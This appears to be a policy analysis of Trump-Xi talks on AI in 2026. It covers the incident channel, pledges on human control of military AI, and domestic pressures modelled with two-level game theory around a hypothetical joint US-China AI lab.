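Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The results fell far short of a joint lab, but the meetings show how the two leaders bargain over AI in practice. Trump was often reluctant to make a deal, while some senators, executives and AI researchers asked for more than he was offering. People who describe such talks as a two-level game usually imagine the reverse, with a president who wants a deal and a Congress or an industry that blocks it.

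### Beijing in May

The two governments described the first summit differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in Chinese farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

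Trump had sounded less certain. In a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reprints, he said he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was keener, and told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting the most powerful models.

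Bessent also doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. For Bessent the American lead made talking safe, while for Trump it meant the United States had a lot to lose from limits. Both can be right, because a country that is ahead risks little by exchanging views but a lot by agreeing to slow down.

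Before the new talks, American and Chinese officials had first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that meeting produced no joint statement or project. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

### Washington in September

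At the trade consultations before the September summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. On the day he met Xi, Trump wrote on social media that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his new name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

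Each government then published its own list of results. The American column below is based on *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), which quotes the White House, and the Chinese column is based on Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
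| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a new name |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel between the two governments | The same |

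AI was the seventh of the eight Chinese items, just before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

Although the disagreement over the name matters little in itself, the promise about the name was the only one of these that an outsider could check the next day, and Beijing did not keep it in its own text. Chinese officials may have thought they were only agreeing to let the Americans use the term. Because there are two separate texts, nobody can look up what the two sides agreed about it.

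The incident channel has a more serious gap, because neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. When a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, which she did not name. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

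Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, supported the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". A joint lab would go far past that limit.

### Shenzhen in November, and Miami

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and three accounts of what they said about AI have come out.

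Xi's statement is the most general. He said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

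Bessent gave the most specific account, on CNBC on 20 November. As AsiaOne reported, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major" military operations, which is much narrower. Few officers would call a drone picking its own target a major operation, though it is a military decision.

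Even the narrower version goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have been referring to Xi's remark about human control, or Chinese officials may have left the point out because they had agreed to less than Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

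The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. By early December there seemed to be no public sign that AI would be a main topic. Neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the dialogue had taken place, unless officials count the leaders' own conversation as that round.

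### What the promises needed at home

Nothing Trump agreed to in these meetings required a vote in Congress, but several of the promises will have little effect unless companies cooperate.

| Promise | What it needs from AI companies | What it needs from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Channel for incidents | Prompt, honest reports of what went wrong | Nothing to open it, but probably a law to make reports compulsory |
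| Exchange of testing methods | Access to models and to the companies' own tests | Nothing while companies cooperate |
| Humans in military decisions | Little, since the armed forces decide how they use AI | Nothing, though Congress could write the rule into law |
| Minimum guardrails | Unknown until somebody defines them | Unknown |

The channel for incidents would depend on the companies' cooperation. If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese network, the company would probably know first. Its staff would have to notice the intrusion, its lawyers would have to agree to tell Washington, and officials would have to decide whether it was serious enough to report to Beijing. The lawyers might hesitate, because the warning could reveal a weakness to Chinese rivals and invite lawsuits. Bessent said in May that everything the companies had done with the government so far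 was voluntary. Anthropic promised in June to report malicious activity to the government, but it made that promise to get its models back on sale.

If a president failed to send a promised warning because nobody had told the White House, that would be a small case of involuntary defection. It would do much less damage than failing to deliver OpenAI's models to a joint lab, because Beijing would not have given anything up in advance in return for the warning.

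The military promise is easier to keep because the government uses the weapons itself. It is also compatible with the Pentagon's demand in February that Anthropic drop its limit on autonomous weapons, although the two seem at odds. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the rule, and a promise about major operations leaves it free to build many of the weapons that Anthropic's terms ruled out.

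Trump had no ratifiers to satisfy. The drafters of the Paris climate agreement kept its promises small to avoid ratifiers, but Trump does not appear to have done the same, because he never asked for more than he got.

### A president who wanted less

Trump's public remarks on guardrails changed only slightly during the year. In May he said they were hard to combine with competition. In September, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By November he favoured minimum guardrails, but according to BigGo Finance he also said that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it.

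The simpler explanation is that Trump meant what he said, though he might have been bargaining, as Schmidt was at Bonn when he pretended to resist a stimulus that he wanted. But Schmidt got something from Carter in return, whereas Trump does not seem to have asked for anything in return for accepting guardrails, and he voiced his doubts to American television audiences as well as to Xi.

He also did not oppose every kind of control. In June his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. He seems to have objected to rules that would bind him as well as the companies, and much less to powers he could use and drop as he liked. A joint lab would come with rules that bind an American president too.

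The executive branch was also divided. Bessent pushed for the incident channel and spoke about testing, while Kratsios warned against going further. Beijing therefore heard more willingness from the Treasury than from the White House, and had to guess which position would prevail.

### When the negotiator is the obstacle

Two-level theory allows for this case. Putnam's example of Woodrow Wilson and the Versailles Treaty shows that a negotiator can block a deal that would have passed. In his introduction to *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of cases that extended the theory, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik called leaders doves if they would personally accept deals closer to the foreign position than their ratifiers wanted, and hawks if they stood further from it than their ratifiers did.

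The invented bargain over a joint lab shows what a hawkish president does to the terms. American ratifiers would again accept any share of 40 or more, and Beijing would accept an American share of up to 70. But suppose the president thinks the United States is winning the race, and would rather go on racing than take less than 60. The product to maximise is now

(x − 60)(70 − x)

which peaks at x = 65. A Senate minimum of 60 produced a share of only 60, but a president who personally values the race at 60 gains nothing there, and so holds out for half of the remaining ten points. American ratifiers then get a better deal than a more willing president would have brought them.

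If the president's own minimum is 75, there is no deal, even though Beijing and every American ratifier would have accepted anything from 40 to 70. No concession Beijing is willing to make about the lab can change this.

Other Americans can put pressure on the president by making failed talks politically damaging. Senators can campaign on the failure, and executives can say publicly that they want limits. Suppose this pressure means the president would lose some number of points if the talks failed.

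| Cost to the president of having no deal | Lowest share the president accepts | American share agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | No deal |
| 10 | 65 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 55 | 62.5 |
| 35 | 40 | 55 |

The first ten points of pressure make a deal possible. Each point after that loses the American side half a point, because Beijing can see that the president needs an agreement. So people who want a deal have to push hard enough to get the president to negotiate, but a president can fairly complain that pushing harder than that weakens the American position. That complaint matters little while there is no deal.

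Beijing could also offer the president something he values outside AI. BigGo Finance reported that Trump asked Xi in Shenzhen to do more for American farmers. Xi could in principle have bought more soybeans in return for firmer guardrails. Both subjects were on the agenda in all three cities, but nothing public suggests that either leader traded one for the other. Beijing may not want firm guardrails much either, since they would also bind Chinese companies.

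A reluctant president would be unusually good at getting the Senate to approve an agreement. Many senators who distrust China belong to Trump's party, and they would find it easier to accept a joint lab if he had agreed to it than if a Democrat had. Richard Nixon's record as an anti-communist protected him in the same way when he went to Beijing in 1972. But a president who signed without enthusiasm might not put much effort into carrying out the deal. Beijing would then have to worry more about the administration neglecting the deal than about the Senate rejecting it.

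### What senators, staff and executives asked for

On 23 September, the day before Trump met Xi in Washington, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump. They asked for a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also wanted technical means of checking that both sides complied. Because those checks would extend to the companies, their proposal was closer to the chemical weapons inspections than to anything Trump agreed to.

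Seventeen senators signed the letter, far fewer than the 67 needed to approve a treaty. Most Democrats did not sign, but that may be only because nobody asked them in time. The letter shows that a president who reached a stronger agreement in Washington or Shenzhen would have had some support in the Senate. It is little evidence of how the fiftieth or sixty-seventh senator, whose vote would be decisive, would have voted.

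Some AI company employees also wanted more. In July more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Such tools would help with the problem the senators raised, since neither government will slow down unless it can see whether the other has.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November, Amodei proposed a law for the leading labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block dangerous training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a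 general pause. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested a global body for AI that would include China.

Companies have a reason to want Beijing included, because a lab that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, and an American law would not bind Chinese labs. According to Axios, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some force, because a firm worth more than a trillion dollars can afford resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. But Amodei's rules would apply to Anthropic immediately and to newcomers only once they reached the frontier.

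The law would make an American promise to China to hold back other labs easier to keep, because it would give a president power over training, which the export letter used against Anthropic in June did not. But it would also weaken the American bargaining position by slowing American labs whether or not Beijing did anything in return. If the slowdown made a continued race 10 points better for Beijing, its ceiling in the invented bargain would fall from 70 to 60, and the American share from 55 to 50. Congress could soften this effect by letting a president suspend some of the limits if China refused to match them.

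Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent systems and other systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress.

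### Campaign money

AI-related political spending in the 2026 midterms mostly concerned domestic regulation. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wanted one light national framework instead of differing state laws, and said it would oppose policies that helped China overtake the United States. Meta set up its own groups to support friendly candidates in state elections.

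Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a stronger law. These are early figures, and the totals for the whole campaign are almost certainly higher.

Neither camp was spending money for or against an agreement with Beijing, but the spending matters indirectly to a joint lab because both camps told voters that the United States should stay ahead of China. Public First Action's aims include export controls on AI chips, so even the more safety-minded camp was helping to elect people who would resist an equal split of inference compute.

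### Pacing, testing and pooling

These groups want different deals, and some would probably prefer no agreement to a joint lab, so they do not form one large American constituency for a deal.

| Who | What they asked for | What it would mean for a joint lab |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen senators | Shared standards, testing and verification | Inspectors might see some secrets, but companies would keep them |
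| *Pacing the Frontier* signers | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Useful for checking on rival labs |
| Amodei | American limits on frontier training | Could hold back the joint lab's rivals, and the lab itself |
| Lehane | A global body that includes China | Depends on the powers of the body |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause | Could make the lab illegal in the United States |

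None of these positions, as stated, includes consent to a merger with a Chinese lab. The last row is the clearest case. Goldstein and Salib's lab works only if it stays the best in the world, and a ban on superintelligence would apply to it before any weaker competitor. Sanders might vote for a treaty that stopped the race but against one that created a joint lab.

A company can also support testing and oppose pooling for the same reasons. Agreed tests let OpenAI show that its models are safe and go on selling them, while pooling would give DeepSeek the methods used to build them. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, a position that gives little support to merging the two countries' labs. An employee who signed the July letter may want both governments to slow down and still refuse to train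 a model alongside DeepSeek's engineers.

More specific steps would be better evidence of consent, such as a board agreeing to negotiate a merger, a company naming the price it would accept for its weights, or researchers signing conditional contracts to work at a joint lab. An inexpensive survey could also ask AI staff separately about pauses, shared testing and shared weights, to find out whether those who want to slow the race would share their work to end it.
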